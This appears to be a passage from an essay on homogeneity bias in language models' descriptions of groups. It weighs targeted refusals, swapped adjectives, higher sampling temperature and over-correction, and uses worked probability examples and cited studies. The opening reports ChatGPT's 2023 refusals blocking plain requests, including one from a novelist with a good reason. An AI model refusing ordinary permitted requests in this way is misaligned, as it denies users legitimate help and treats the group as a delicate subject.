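A model that refuses to describe a group won't add another cliché, but ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 blocked the plainest requests and not the prompts most likely to produce stereotypes. They would also have blocked a novelist with a good reason to ask. If a model describes Mainlanders but refuses to describe Islanders, it still singles out Islanders by treating them as a delicate subject.

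A better version would decline only the generic portrait. The model could respond that Islanders have little in common and prompt the user for the character's job, or offer three very different people to choose from. This would take the user a few seconds and lead to a more specific request. It seems promising, but there is no direct evidence yet of how well it works.

### More praise, more randomness and no differences

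Replacing insults with compliments doesn't add variety. Suppose a model describes six of ten Islanders as lazy and four as rude, and its developers change "lazy" to "resilient" and "rude" to "proud". The probability of differentiation is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48 before and after. The new words may also imply something unflattering if the model uses them only for Islanders.

Raising the temperature adds variety, but often by making nonsensical words more likely. Suppose that after "She works as a", a model gives "doctor" a probability of 90% and "lawyer" 9%, and divides the last 1% equally among 100 words that make no sense there. At a temperature of 2, "doctor" falls to 42%, "lawyer" rises to 13%, and the nonsensical words together rise to 44%. This explains the gibberish that Wang and colleagues got from GPT-4. A moderate increase can still be useful, and Zhang and colleagues found that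 it works well with verbalized sampling.

A model can also go too far and erase real differences between groups. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), simulated people judged claims with nearly the same accuracy whatever their ethnicity or politics, while real people's accuracy varied more. A model that ignored the word "Islander" would show no homogeneity bias, but it wouldn't help someone writing about life on the islands.

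Lahoti and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by asking for lists of, for example, female musicians. A good list should include women of different ethnicities but no men, and their critique procedure did well at meeting both requirements. Similarly, descriptions of Islanders should differ from descriptions of Mainlanders about as much as the two peoples do, and from one another about as much as individual Islanders do.
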